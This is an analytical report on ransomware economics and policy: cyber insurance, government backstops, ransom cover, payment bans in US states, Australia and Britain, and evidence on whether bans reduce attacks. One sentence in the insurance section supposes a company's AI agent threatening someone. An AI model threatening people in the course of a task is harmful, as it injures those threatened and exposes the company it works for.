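Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million, and if the losses are independent, more than twenty would be very unusual. If the losses instead all come from the failure of one shared cloud service, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still $1 million a year, but a bad year costs $100 million. If each customer pays $2,400 a year, that is about 42 years of premiums.

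Cyber insurers face correlated losses, which tend to arrive together. Modelling by two insurers and a reinsurance broker suggests that a single malicious program could cost insurers a full year of worldwide cyber premiums, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. AI could make such events more likely by helping attackers exploit one flaw against many organisations before they can patch it. Munich Re expects AI agents to increase the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term.

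Insurers protect themselves partly by excluding some events, the best known being war, but war exclusions are hard to apply to computer attacks. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ruled that a traditional war exclusion did not stop the drug company Merck from claiming for damage from NotPetya, a destructive 2017 program that the American and British governments blamed on Russia. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion does not apply to an ordinary criminal's ransom demand, but disputes are likely where gangs cooperate with governments.

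An insurer normally pays for a ransomware attack whether or not the criminal used AI. AI exclusions concern a different kind of loss and have appeared mainly in other types of insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Swiss Re says standard cyber policies may already cover some failures of a customer's own AI, because a model can count as part of the customer's computer system. A company whose AI agent threatened someone could therefore lack clear cover under either its liability policy or its cyber policy.

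### Proposals for a government backstop

A backstop is a government promise to cover insured losses above a set size. If insurers had to pay the first $20 billion of a cyber catastrophe and the government paid 80% of the rest, a $50 billion event would cost the government $24 billion and insurers $26 billion. Insurers could then offer higher limits and would have less need for exclusions.

The US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2022 that federal agencies assess whether a government backstop for cyber insurance was needed, and the Treasury began consulting that year. The existing federal backstop for terrorism covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism, which is unlikely for a crime committed for money. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, covers physical damage from cyberterrorism but not ordinary ransomware. Neither country appears to have created a general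 cyber backstop by early December 2026.

Supporters of a government backstop argue that governments will step in after a disaster anyway, as Britain did with its loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, and that a scheme agreed in advance could charge for the protection. Opponents point out that private insurers are still eager to sell more cover. A backstop also creates moral hazard if insurers stop checking customers whose largest losses would fall on taxpayers.

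Governments can do more than share losses. *The government behind insurance governance* (Baker and Shortland, 2023) groups public support for insurance into regulating risky activity, investing in reducing risk, and co-insurance, in which the state carries part of the loss. A backstop could combine all three by requiring insurers to demand tested backups and share claims data. But it would do little about everyday extortion, because thousands of separate $50,000 losses would never reach its threshold, and most small firms have no cyber insurance.

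### Ending or limiting cover for ransoms

Ramjee and Leverett argue that insurers should reconsider covering ransoms because the payments could bankrupt them. Their argument uses ruin theory, the classical mathematics of insurers' solvency. An insurer's money at time *t* is

*U*(*t*) = *u* + *ct* − (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ)

where *u* is its starting capital, *c* is the premium it collects per unit of time, and each *X* is a claim paid so far. Ruin occurs if *U* falls below zero. The classical model assumes that claims are independent and follow the same probability distribution.

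Ramjee and Leverett found that ransom payments violate the second assumption, because their distribution differs between strains of ransomware. Ransoms are also heavy-tailed, meaning a few are enormous. Among the Dutch victims who paid, the median ransom was €35,000 but the average was €431,002. An insurer that estimates its risk from last year's gangs could badly underestimate the cost of a new one.

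This is a good reason not to rely on the classical model, but it doesn't show that ransoms are uninsurable. A sub-limit caps each payment, however large the demand. Removing ransom cover could increase other claims, since a victim that can't pay may be shut down for longer. Ramjee and Leverett suggest that ending cover might also deter attackers, but they can't test that with their payment data.

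Ending ransom cover might not stop insured victims from paying. Meurs and colleagues point out that a payout for other losses could free up money for the ransom. Victims with large reserves could still pay, while a small firm without backups might have to close. One company in their later study, with no backups and revenue of at least €100 million, refused a second demand of about €1.3 million and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. A small company might not survive a similar loss relative to its income.

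Most small firms have no cyber insurance, so they would lose nothing directly if insurers stopped covering ransoms, and they might benefit if attackers earned less. Insured firms would be worse off unless their policies still covered recovery and lost income.

A more moderate option is to make paying less attractive than recovering. Meurs and colleagues suggest higher limits for lost business than for ransoms, or co-insurance, under which the victim pays part of the ransom. The policy in the earlier example favoured payment because it covered 90% of a €100,000 ransom but only half of a €60,000 business loss. If it covered half of the ransom and 90% of the business loss, paying would cost the victim €50,000 and refusing would cost €6,000.

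Since April 2023, a business in France can claim on its insurance for a cyberattack only if it files a police complaint within 72 hours of learning about the attack. The rule applies to all insured losses from the attack, not just ransoms, and it does not forbid ransom payments. It gives investigators information early. However, a small firm that misses the deadline in the confusion after an attack could lose its whole claim, and the rule does nothing to make uninsured victims report. More complaints would not by themselves show that fewer victims pay ransoms.

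### Pooled and subsidised cover

Councils and schools can insure one another through a public risk pool, in which members pay into a common fund that compensates those that suffer losses. A pool has no shareholders to pay, and it can buy reinsurance and run a single response team for all its members. Many American towns already buy insurance through pools run by associations of local governments.

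England has a similar arrangement for state schools. The Department for Education's Risk Protection Arrangement, which schools can join instead of buying commercial insurance, added cyber cover in 2022. To qualify, schools had to keep offline backups, train staff and write a response plan. These conditions suit organisations with tight budgets because they depend more on habits than on expensive equipment.

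A pool for councils would cost more. If each of 300 councils had a 1% annual chance of a loss like Redcar and Cleveland's £8.7 million, the pool would need about £26 million a year, or £87,000 per council, before running costs and reserves. Membership might have to be compulsory, because otherwise well-protected councils could leave and the price would rise for the rest. The pool would also need reinsurance or a government guarantee in case many councils had losses at once, since a single attack can reach many of them through a shared supplier, as happened to 22 local governments in Texas in 2019.

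Small firms are harder to insure this way because there are so many of them. A subsidy of £100 a year for each of Britain's 1.4 million small and medium-sized employers would cost £140 million a year, well above the £90 million the government has promised small firms over three years. Under a cheaper model that already exists, British organisations with turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with a Cyber Essentials certificate. That is about 13% of the government's figure for the average cost of a significant attack, but it could pay for the first days of expert help.

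Public money would do most to reduce extortion if subsidised policies paid generously for recovery and nothing for ransoms. A thief who stole such a policy would learn that the insurer would help the victim rebuild but would not pay any of the ransom. These policies would still need an emergency fund for cases where recovery failed and a school or council could not provide an essential service.

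## Laws that forbid or restrict ransom payments

A law can forbid victims to pay ransoms with their own money, which an insurer cannot do by refusing to cover ransoms. A full ban would apply to every victim in a country, and no country appears to have one for ransomware. A targeted ban covers only some victims, usually public bodies. A prior-approval rule requires victims to get consent before paying, while a reporting rule lets them pay but requires them to tell the government. Sanctions law forbids payments to named people and groups, whoever the victim is.

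| Place | Who has to comply | Ransom payments | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State and local bodies, including schools and universities | Forbidden, along with any contact | Report attack within 24 hours | Law since 2021 |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Forbidden | Report attack within 12 hours | Law since 2022 |
| Ohio | Local governments | Only after a formal vote | Report attack within 7 days, and to the auditor within 30 | Law since September 2025 |
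| New York | Municipalities and public authorities | Allowed | Report attack within 72 hours, payment within 24, reasons within 30 days | Law since 2025 |
| Australia | Businesses with turnover of A$3 million or more, and critical infrastructure | Allowed | Report payment within 72 hours | Law since May 2025 |
| United States (federal) | Critical infrastructure | Allowed | Report attack within 72 hours, payment within 24 | Final rule still pending in September 2026 |
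| UK | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Forbidden | Not yet announced in full | Planned |
| UK | Medium and large organisations outside the ban | Allowed | Report attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, payment within 24 hours | Planned |

Where the table says "allowed", sanctions still apply.

### Four American states

States differ in what they require county staff to do after ransomware locks their files.

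North Carolina forbids public entities from paying a ransom or replying to a ransom note. The ban, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Various Technology Regulations*, has no exemptions and no stated penalty. Public entities must also report an attack to the state's Department of Information Technology within 24 hours, according to Connell Foley's *Two States Now Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*.

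The no-contact rule removes the temptation to bargain, but it also takes away the benefits of talking to attackers. The law firm Connell Foley points out that these talks can show a victim how far the attack has spread and buy time to secure the network. Even a victim that never intends to pay can benefit in these ways.

The North Carolina ban also seems to leave out gangs that only steal files and threaten to publish them, because it applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it. There is more reason to ban payments to gangs that only steal files, since those payments buy only a promise that the gang may break, while paying for a decryption key may at least restore a public service.

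Florida's ban doesn't have this gap, because the Florida Legislature's *CS/HB 7055* (2022) defines ransomware to include demands made to prevent publication. A Florida county has to report by nine on Monday evening to two state offices and the local sheriff, giving the date of the last backup and the details of the demand. Staff may talk to the attackers, but the county "may not pay or otherwise comply" under the Florida Statutes' *Ransomware incident compliance*, which was still current in autumn 2025. That one-sentence ban states no penalty either.

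Florida's ban covers fewer victims, however. It excludes state universities by definition, and apparently school districts too, since they are not state agencies, counties or municipalities. An attacker would therefore have a better chance of a legal payment from a school district in Florida than from one in North Carolina.

Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 9.64*, a county can pay a ransom if its legislative authority passes a resolution explaining why payment is in the county's best interest. The authority can call an emergency meeting at less than 24 hours' notice, according to the State of Ohio's *Cyber Webinar Presentation*. The county has a week from discovering the incident to notify the state's homeland security division and 30 days to notify the state auditor.

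The law firm Eckert Seamans' *Cybersecurity Data Protection Privacy Update April 2026* (2026) notes that Ohio gives no guidance on what "best interest" means. It is also uncertain whether the rule covers school districts. Thompson Hine's *Ohio enacts law regulating ransomware payments and cybersecurity* observes that the definition of a local government doesn't name them. The definition's general wording may still include them.

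A vote on a ransom payment makes officials answer to the people whose money they are spending. But the Ohio Auditor of State's *Adoption of Cybersecurity Program* (2025) describes the vote as public, so attackers can follow it. If the resolution explains that the county has no other way to recover, the gang has little reason to lower its price. Ohio keeps incident reports out of the public record, but that secrecy offers less protection if the council has to explain the same facts in a resolution.

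New York lets victims decide whether to pay. A county has 72 hours to report an attack and any ransom demand, and must notify the state within 24 hours if it pays. New York's *General Municipal Law § 995-c* also requires it to explain within 30 days why payment was necessary, what alternatives it considered and how it checked for sanctions. The state's financial regulator has set the same two payment deadlines for banks and insurers since December 2023. Having to list alternatives may make officials look harder for them, but the state receives the explanation only after the ransom is paid.

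### Reporting in Australia and at federal level

Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required businesses with annual turnover of at least A$3 million, and many operators of critical infrastructure, to report any payment to an extortionist within 72 hours of making it or learning that someone made it for them. Gifts and services count as payments. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active* lists what a report must contain, including the demand, the amount paid, the flaw the attackers used and a short account of the negotiations.

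Companies might hide ransom payments if their reports could be used against them in court, so Australian law bars the use of these reports as evidence in most proceedings against the company, with exceptions such as false reporting. The penalty for not reporting is up to 60 penalty units, or A$19,800. That is about 2% of an A$1 million ransom, so a company that badly wants secrecy could treat it as a small extra cost. The government focused on education until the end of 2025 and began active enforcement in January 2026.

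Victims reported 94 payments in the first eight months, 19 of them by critical infrastructure operators, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). These figures don't show how often victims pay, because the rule doesn't require companies to report attacks in which they refused to pay.

The US federal rule would record both. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but its duties start only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes the detailed rule. Until then, a power company that pays a ransom has no duty under the act to tell CISA. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) reported in September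 that the agency had still not announced a publication date and that the final text could change who is covered.

### Sanctions

Sanctions forbid payments to people and organisations on a government's list. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty even if the victim didn't know who was behind the attack. The maximum in 2025 was about $378,000 or twice the payment, whichever was higher, so a $1 million ransom could lead to a $2 million penalty. Anyone who breaks the rules deliberately can go to prison.

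A victim can ask OFAC for a licence to pay, but under its 2021 guidance OFAC reviews these requests with a presumption of denial. OFAC also promises to treat victims more leniently if they quickly report the attack to the police and cooperate. Sanctions law therefore works partly as an informal reporting requirement, because telling the police is the easiest way for victims to protect themselves against a later penalty.

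Victims struggle to work out whether their money will reach someone under sanctions. The American, British and Australian governments sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, in May 2024. LockBit's affiliates appear to pass about a fifth of each ransom to the group, so a victim that pays an unknown affiliate may also be paying him. Gangs respond to sanctions by changing names. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, its members used several different brands of ransomware, which made it harder for victims to recognise them.

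Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. Enforcement against people who pay them is much rarer. British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Sanctioning more criminals does little to deter a victim from paying if the victim can't identify the attacker and doesn't expect anyone to investigate.

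### The British plan

The UK government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet law. Ministers intend to include it in the National Security Bill and to give more detail in the National Cyber Action Plan, due the following week. The government calls the ban the first of its kind. North Carolina and Florida already ban payments by public bodies, but the British ban would apply nationally and cover private companies.

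The planned UK ban would also cover attacks in which criminals only steal data, and organisations that paid would face sanctions, including fines, according to BBC reporting cited by Zorz (2026) in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. The government has not announced how large the fines would be. Fining a public hospital would take money from patient care and return it to the Treasury, which funds the hospital. Penalising the executives who approved the payment would avoid that problem, but some respondents to the government's 2025 consultation worried about treating victims as criminals.

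The ban's scope is still unclear. The UK government's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), its response to that consultation, limited the ban to infrastructure operators that already have a regulator or similar authority. Communications is one of the 13 critical sectors, but the government hasn't decided which internet providers, cloud platforms and data centres would be included, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

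In 2025 the government was also still considering how the ban should treat supply chains. If it covered hospitals but not suppliers such as Synnovis, the part-private NHS pathology service attacked in 2024, attackers could disrupt those hospitals through a company that was free to pay.

The government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban applies to them, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. The objection matters little for schools, councils and NHS hospitals, which anyone can recognise, but it is stronger for a data centre or a private logistics company. Attackers might learn its status only after they have broken in and done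 much of the work, perhaps by finding the government's notice among the stolen files.

Medium and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. The plan uses the definitions of company size in company law. A company generally stops being small when it exceeds two of three limits, which since April 2025 have been turnover of £15 million, assets of £7.5 million and 50 employees. Smaller firms could report voluntarily, with some help from the £90 million fund described earlier.

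Britain has roughly 38,000 medium and 8,000 large businesses, classed by number of staff. At the rates in the government's breaches survey, 3% and 7%, about 1,700 of them would experience ransomware in a year. That is more than five times the number of voluntary reports in the past year, but only about an eighth of the survey's implied total for all employers. The survey includes failed attacks, which the reporting rule may not cover. Even so, most victims would probably have no duty to report.

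The plan also leaves out a step the government promised to develop in 2025. Victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying. Officials would have offered advice and reviewed the payment, and could have blocked it if it might break sanctions or terrorist-financing law. Otherwise, the victim would have decided whether to pay. Under the new plan, an organisation outside the ban reports a payment within 24 hours of making it.

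Under the earlier scheme, victims would have notified officials before paying, so officials could have told them about a decryption key the police already held or warned them that a gang rarely restores files. After a payment, officials can only try to trace it. But the scheme needed staff who could answer within hours, since some attackers allow only two or three days. Respondents to the consultation doubted that the government could review payments from the whole economy that quickly, and they split almost evenly on the scheme, 47% for and 44% against. The first report on an attack will sometimes arrive before the victim pays, so officials could still use it to offer advice, but they would have no new power to stop the payment.

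### Three positions on a ban

Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the NCSC, is the best-known British supporter of a ban. He has argued for several years that governments should find a way to make one work, because payments keep the criminals in business.

The best argument for his position rests on the externality described earlier. A company that follows advice not to pay accepts a loss for the benefit of strangers, and a law would make every company do the same. A law also protects managers who want to refuse. A chief executive whose systems are down faces pressure from customers, shareholders and staff, and can refuse more easily if paying is illegal. This may be why public-sector and critical infrastructure organisations, which the British ban would cover, supported it more strongly in the consultation (82%) than other respondents did (69%). The respondents chose to take part,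 so the figures may not represent either group.

Britain already forbids ransoms to terrorist groups, even when a hostage may die. It is hard to explain why a company should have more freedom to pay a criminal gang to recover its accounts. One answer is that terrorist kidnappings of British citizens are rare, while ransomware hits thousands of organisations every year, and many would have to decide whether to pay without help from the state.

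The Ransomware Task Force, a group of companies, officials and researchers convened by the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wants governments to prepare before any ban on ransom payments. Its members couldn't agree on a ban in their 2021 report. In 2024 its co-chairs published a roadmap of 16 milestones to reach before a ban, grouped under preparedness, deterrence, disruption of the gangs and response to attacks.

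The timing of harms and benefits favours this approach. A ban hurts unprepared victims immediately, while any fall in attacks comes later, once criminals notice that payments have stopped. Small organisations would suffer most, because they are the least likely to have working backups. As with sextortion, the gang could also threaten to report a victim that had paid. Connell Foley warns that public bodies forbidden to pay may stop buying cyber insurance, and would then lose the response specialists that come with it.

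A government that waits for preparation to be complete may never ban payments. The federal reporting rule is much simpler than a ban, yet it was still unfinished four and a half years after Congress passed the law requiring it. Milestones without dates also give opponents of a ban a reason to postpone it indefinitely. A government could instead pass the ban now, have it take effect in two or three years, and use that time to test backups in the organisations it will cover.

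Researchers at RUSI have favoured a third approach, which regulates the specialists who negotiate with attackers and arrange payments. Only accredited firms could do this work. To keep their accreditation, they might have to try every other means of recovery first, check for sanctions, report each case and charge fixed fees instead of a percentage of the ransom. A regulator would find it far easier to supervise a few dozen firms than hundreds of thousands of possible victims. The specialists are also present when the victim decides whether to pay, while an official may not receive a report of the attack until days later.

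Accreditation would not stop payments, though, and it could make paying look respectable. It would also miss victims who can't afford a specialist or who pay the attacker directly. It fits best alongside a targeted ban, as a way to supervise the private companies still allowed to pay.

### A hospital that can't restore its systems

A ban on ransom payments is hardest to justify when attackers have locked a hospital's patient records and destroyed its backups. Suppose they demand £1 million. Recovering without the decryption key would take six weeks and cost £10 million. With the key, it would take four weeks and cost £8 million, including the ransom. A ban would therefore cost the hospital an extra £2 million, and its patients would face two more weeks of cancelled operations and diverted ambulances.

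The difference is only two weeks because a hospital that gets a key still has to remove the attackers, decrypt each machine and check that it works. When a gang attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, the government refused to pay, and the attackers handed over a key for free within a week. The health service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. Comparing six weeks of disruption with an immediate recovery would greatly exaggerate how much a ban delays recovery.

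Someone could still die in those two weeks. The harm falls on the hospital's patients, patients at neighbouring hospitals that take its emergencies, and whoever funds the hospital. If the ban works, it benefits future victims elsewhere. A government that forbids payment for everyone's sake has a strong reason to reimburse the extra £2 million from general taxation, but the money can't undo the harm of a delayed cancer operation.

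An exemption for cases where life is in danger therefore seems humane. Respondents to the 2025 consultation had mixed views on exemptions, and those who wanted them mostly cited public safety or national security. One respondent suggested tight rules and high-level approval. The government had not announced any exemption by 5 December 2026.

Whether an exemption would encourage attacks depends partly on what attacks cost. Suppose the ransom is $1 million and 5% of successfully attacked hospitals qualify for the exemption and pay. Each successful attack would then bring in $50,000 on average. At the 2% success rate used earlier, attempts costing $5,000 each would bring the cost per success to $250,000, and the attacker would lose money. At $50 per attempt, each success would cost only $2,500, and the attacker would make a large profit. The attacker would break even if just one in 400 successful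 attacks led to a payment. Cheap AI-driven attacks could therefore make even a rarely used exemption profitable for attackers, although at that cost a few illegal payments would have the same effect.

A skilled gang that can handle only a few victims at a time would also compare hospitals with other targets. If about 27% of ordinary organisations pay, as Sophos's survey implies, hospitals that pay 5% of the time are a poor choice. An exemption would draw such gangs towards hospitals only if hospitals pay more than other targets, for example because ministers grant the exemption whenever a hospital asks.

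The more serious problem with allowing hospitals to pay only when lives are at risk is that attackers influence how dangerous an attack is. The exemption would give a gang a reason to lock the intensive care unit instead of the billing office, so it could make attacks on hospitals more harmful even if they became no more frequent. Requiring a hospital to show that it had tested its backups would avoid rewarding neglect. But the hospital most likely to need the exemption is one whose backups failed, and refusing it would endanger patients who aren't responsible for how the hospital was managed.

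If a ban has no exemptions, attackers may not believe the government will enforce it in every case. The Ransomware Task Force warned in 2021 that criminals would respond to a ban by attacking hospitals and other essential services to test governments' resolve. A minister who expects patients to die may find a way to let a hospital pay. If attackers expect this too, the ban has an exemption in practice, with no limits on its use.

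A government that wants to exempt hospitals from a payment ban could limit the damage by having a national official outside the hospital make each decision and keep it confidential. The official would approve payment only for a decryption key that doctors and engineers expect to speed up urgent care. Payments to stop the release of stolen records would never qualify, since they can't restore a service. The law would also have to address sanctions, because a hospital with permission to pay might still commit an offence by paying a sanctioned gang.

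Where a country can guarantee hospitals help, that is probably better than exempting them from the ban. With spare servers, a response team on call and agreements to move patients, the hospital might recover without the key in four weeks instead of six, and the ban would no longer prolong the disruption for its patients. The strongest reason to give hospitals a later starting date than councils or schools is that this help has to be in place before the ban takes effect.

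## Whether payment bans reduce attacks

A payment ban reduces attacks only if victims obey it and criminals then find attacking less worthwhile. The ban's effect on attacks is harder to establish than whether victims obey it, because attack numbers rise and fall for many other reasons.

### What would count as evidence

A good test would compare attacks on organisations covered by a ban with attacks on similar organisations outside it, before and after the ban starts. Suppose attacks on covered organisations fall from 100 a year to 70, while attacks on the others fall from 100 to 90. Without the ban, attacks on covered organisations would presumably also have fallen by about 10, so the ban may have prevented the other 20.

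Displacement can distort this comparison. If the ban only moves ten attacks from covered organisations to others, the counts become 90 and 110. The same subtraction then suggests that the ban prevented 20 attacks, although the total hasn't changed. Conversely, if criminals can't tell which organisations the ban covers and attack the whole country less, both counts fall together and the ban appears to do nothing. Adding similar organisations in a country without a ban to the comparison would help to detect both errors.

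For the comparison to be valid, victims also have to report the same share of attacks throughout. If real attacks fall from 100 to 80 but a new law raises the share that victims report from 30% to 60%, reported attacks rise from 30 to 48. Florida introduced its ban and its 12-hour reporting deadline together, so its official count could rise even if attacks fell.

Chance affects yearly counts most when attacks are few. If attacks occur independently, the count typically varies from year to year by about the square root of its average. A state that averages 20 attacks a year will often record four or five more or fewer. A ban that prevented 20% of attacks would lower the average by only four, to 16. Even if the ban had no effect, the state would record 16 or fewer attacks in about 22% of years.

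That state would need about 18 years of records before the ban and another 18 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It could detect a 50% fall with two or three years on each side. A national ban is easier to test because it covers more incidents. The Home Office estimates that British government, health and justice bodies report about 86 ransomware incidents a year. At that rate, detecting a 20% fall would take about four years of records on each side instead of 18.

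These periods are minimums because real attacks come in clusters, as they did in Texas in 2019. In Britain, ransomware reports to the data protection regulator rose from 173 in the first quarter of 2023 to 511 in the second, then fell to 211.

### Attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina is the better test because it has required local governments to report cyber incidents since 2019, two years before its ban. Local governments, community colleges and public schools reported 17 ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2019, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *NC's Whole of State* (2021). They reported 17 more in 2020, though the new reporting requirement may explain part of the increase.

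North Carolina's ban became law in November 2021. In the first half of 2022, ransomware hit two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022). None of the ten paid, so public bodies seem to have obeyed the ban. But at that pace the state would have recorded 20 attacks by the end of the year, above the 2020 peak. Jim Weaver, the state's chief information officer, said it was too early to judge the ban but expected it to deter attackers eventually.

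A broader count that includes incidents other than ransomware also shows no immediate fall. *Top 10 Cybersecurity Trends* (Tufts, 2025) lists 10 significant incidents in North Carolina's public sector in 2019, 24 in 2020, more than 20 in 2021 and nine in the first three months of 2022. *Collective Defense and Support* (North Carolina Department of Information Technology, 2022) puts the 2021 figure at 29, or about seven a quarter. Chance could easily account for the difference between that average and the nine incidents in early 2022.

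Neither North Carolina nor Florida appears to publish a regular count of ransomware attacks on public bodies. The information victims give North Carolina's IT department about an incident is not a public record, according to Mondaq's *To Pay the Ransom or Not to Pay the Ransom*. Florida's cybersecurity centre sends incident reports to legislative leaders every quarter under the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes*. Both states could publish yearly totals without naming any victim.

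The longest public series comes from the technology website Comparitech, which collects publicly known attacks on American government organisations. Subtracting the two states' attacks from its national totals leaves the rest of the country as a comparison group.

| Year | North Carolina | Florida | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | 104 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 83 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
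| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 76 |
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 78 |

North Carolina had 10 attacks in the three years before its payment ban (2019 to 2021) and five in the three years after. Over the same periods, attacks in the rest of the country fell by 21%. If North Carolina had followed that trend, it would have had about eight attacks after the ban, so the apparent benefit is three fewer attacks in three years. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that favourable nearly three times in ten. The result also depends heavily on 2019. Without that year, the average falls only from 2 attacks a year before the ban to 1.7 after it.

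In Florida, by contrast, attacks rose from an average of 5.7 a year in 2019–2021 to 6.5 a year in 2023–2024, while attacks in the rest of the country fell 5%. The comparison excludes 2022 because Florida's ban took effect that July. Comparitech dates both bans to 2021 and describes a promising dip in each state afterwards, but Florida's fall to two attacks in 2021 came before its ban.

These counts also miss most attacks. For 2020, Comparitech found three in North Carolina, while cities and counties there must have reported at least 14. For all of 2022, it found one, although the state knew of five outside education by the end of June. If a smaller share of attacks were publicized after the ban, the count would fall even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Cyber Florida's *Florida Ransomware Incidents 2020-2024* has a similar weakness because it relies on news reports. It found 30 incidents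 over five years, compared with 18 over the previous four, but it counts hospitals, businesses and charities together with public bodies.

Attacks on victims outside the ban provide a rough check. In 2024, reported ransomware incidents across all kinds of victims in North Carolina rose 44%, from 843 to 1,215, according to WRAL's *Ransomware attacks surge in NC, hacker negotiator shares perspective* (2026). Known attacks on government bodies stayed at two. This is weak evidence that the ban reduced attacks, because a 44% rise from two would have meant only about one more attack.

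Better defences could also explain any real fall in attacks in North Carolina. The budget that contained the ban also provided $7.5 million a year for cybersecurity, and the state had recently extended intrusion detection to 42 counties, school districts and colleges.

Critics of the bans have equally weak evidence. *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won’t Help* argues that attacks on American towns and cities increased after mayors pledged in 2019 not to pay. In the Comparitech series, attacks on government bodies fell from 118 in 2019 to 93 in 2020 and 59 in 2021. Attacks may have risen in the months just after the pledge, but the later figures don't support the claim. The pledge was also unenforced, which makes it a poor test of a legal ban.

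Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022) that attackers might keep targeting states with bans, even at a loss, because stopping would encourage more states to pass them. That would make sense for a single gang that controlled the whole market, but one affiliate among many would be spending time on victims that can't pay so that rival criminals could keep earning elsewhere. Attackers therefore face their own free-rider problem, which makes a coordinated campaign against bans unlikely.

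A simpler explanation is that many attackers don't know the law or don't check who the victim is. Callow pointed out in StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat* that a foreign criminal might not realise that an American "corporation" can be a public body. In July 2024, two years after Florida's ban began, the RansomHub group attacked the state's health department. The group received no ransom and published 100 gigabytes of data. The breach affected nearly 730,000 people.

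A ban also takes less income from attackers if its targets seldom paid before it. Among American government victims whose response is public, Comparitech counts 36 that paid between 2018 and 2024 and about 220 that refused, a payment rate of 14%. That rate is too low because victims that refuse are more willing to say so. Sophos reports a payment rate of 72% for state and local governments, but its figure covers many countries and only victims whose data was encrypted. The true rate before the bans was probably between these figures, but the gap is too wide to tell how much income the bans removed.

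### Falling payments and rising attack claims

Victims everywhere have become less willing to pay, mostly without any ban. If criminals respond to lower payment rates, attacks should have fallen too.

The response firm Coveware has the longest series of payment rates. The share of its clients that paid fell from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a review by Veeam, which now owns Coveware. The rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and 20% in the fourth. A later edition (2026) gives 23% for the first quarter of 2026 and a record low of 19% for the second.

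Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found a later and steeper fall in payment rates. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives its rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. But gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, and the total paid hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis had traced about $820 million for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million, compared with a final $892 million for 2024.

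A third series shows no comparable fall. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%.

| Series | Whom it covers | Earlier payment rate | Latest payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Clients of one response firm | 77% in 2019 | 19% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Chainalysis | Victims worldwide, using traced payments | 78.9% in 2022 | About 28% in 2025 |
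| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data was encrypted | About 50% over four years | 48% in the 2026 report |

The series differ partly because they cover different victims. Veeam warns that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. Sophos's rate for all attacked organisations, about 27%, is close to the other two series for 2025, so the three differ much less for that year than for earlier ones.

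The overall payment rate could also fall because the mix of attacks changes, even if victims are no more likely to refuse the same kind of demand. Suppose 50% of victims whose files are encrypted pay, but only 15% of those threatened just with publication of stolen data. If theft-only cases grow from 10% to 60% of attacks, the overall rate falls from about 47% to 29%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Coveware's payment rate for theft-only cases also fell, from 25% in late 2025 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

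Victims have good reason to distrust attackers' promises to delete stolen data. Police who disrupted LockBit in 2024 found that it had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022, despite repeated payments. In June 2026, a group called Icarus told the software company Klue that it was deleting stolen data. Another group then posted what appeared to be data from Klue's customers and demanded its own ransom.

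Part of the rise in claimed attacks may reflect more victims refusing to pay, rather than more attacks. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* points out that gangs mainly use leak sites to expose victims who refuse, so more refusals mean more posts. Suppose gangs post every victim who doesn't pay, and the payment rate falls from 64% to 29%. If attacks stayed at 1,000 a year, posts would rise from 360 to 710. A 50% rise in posts would therefore mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter.

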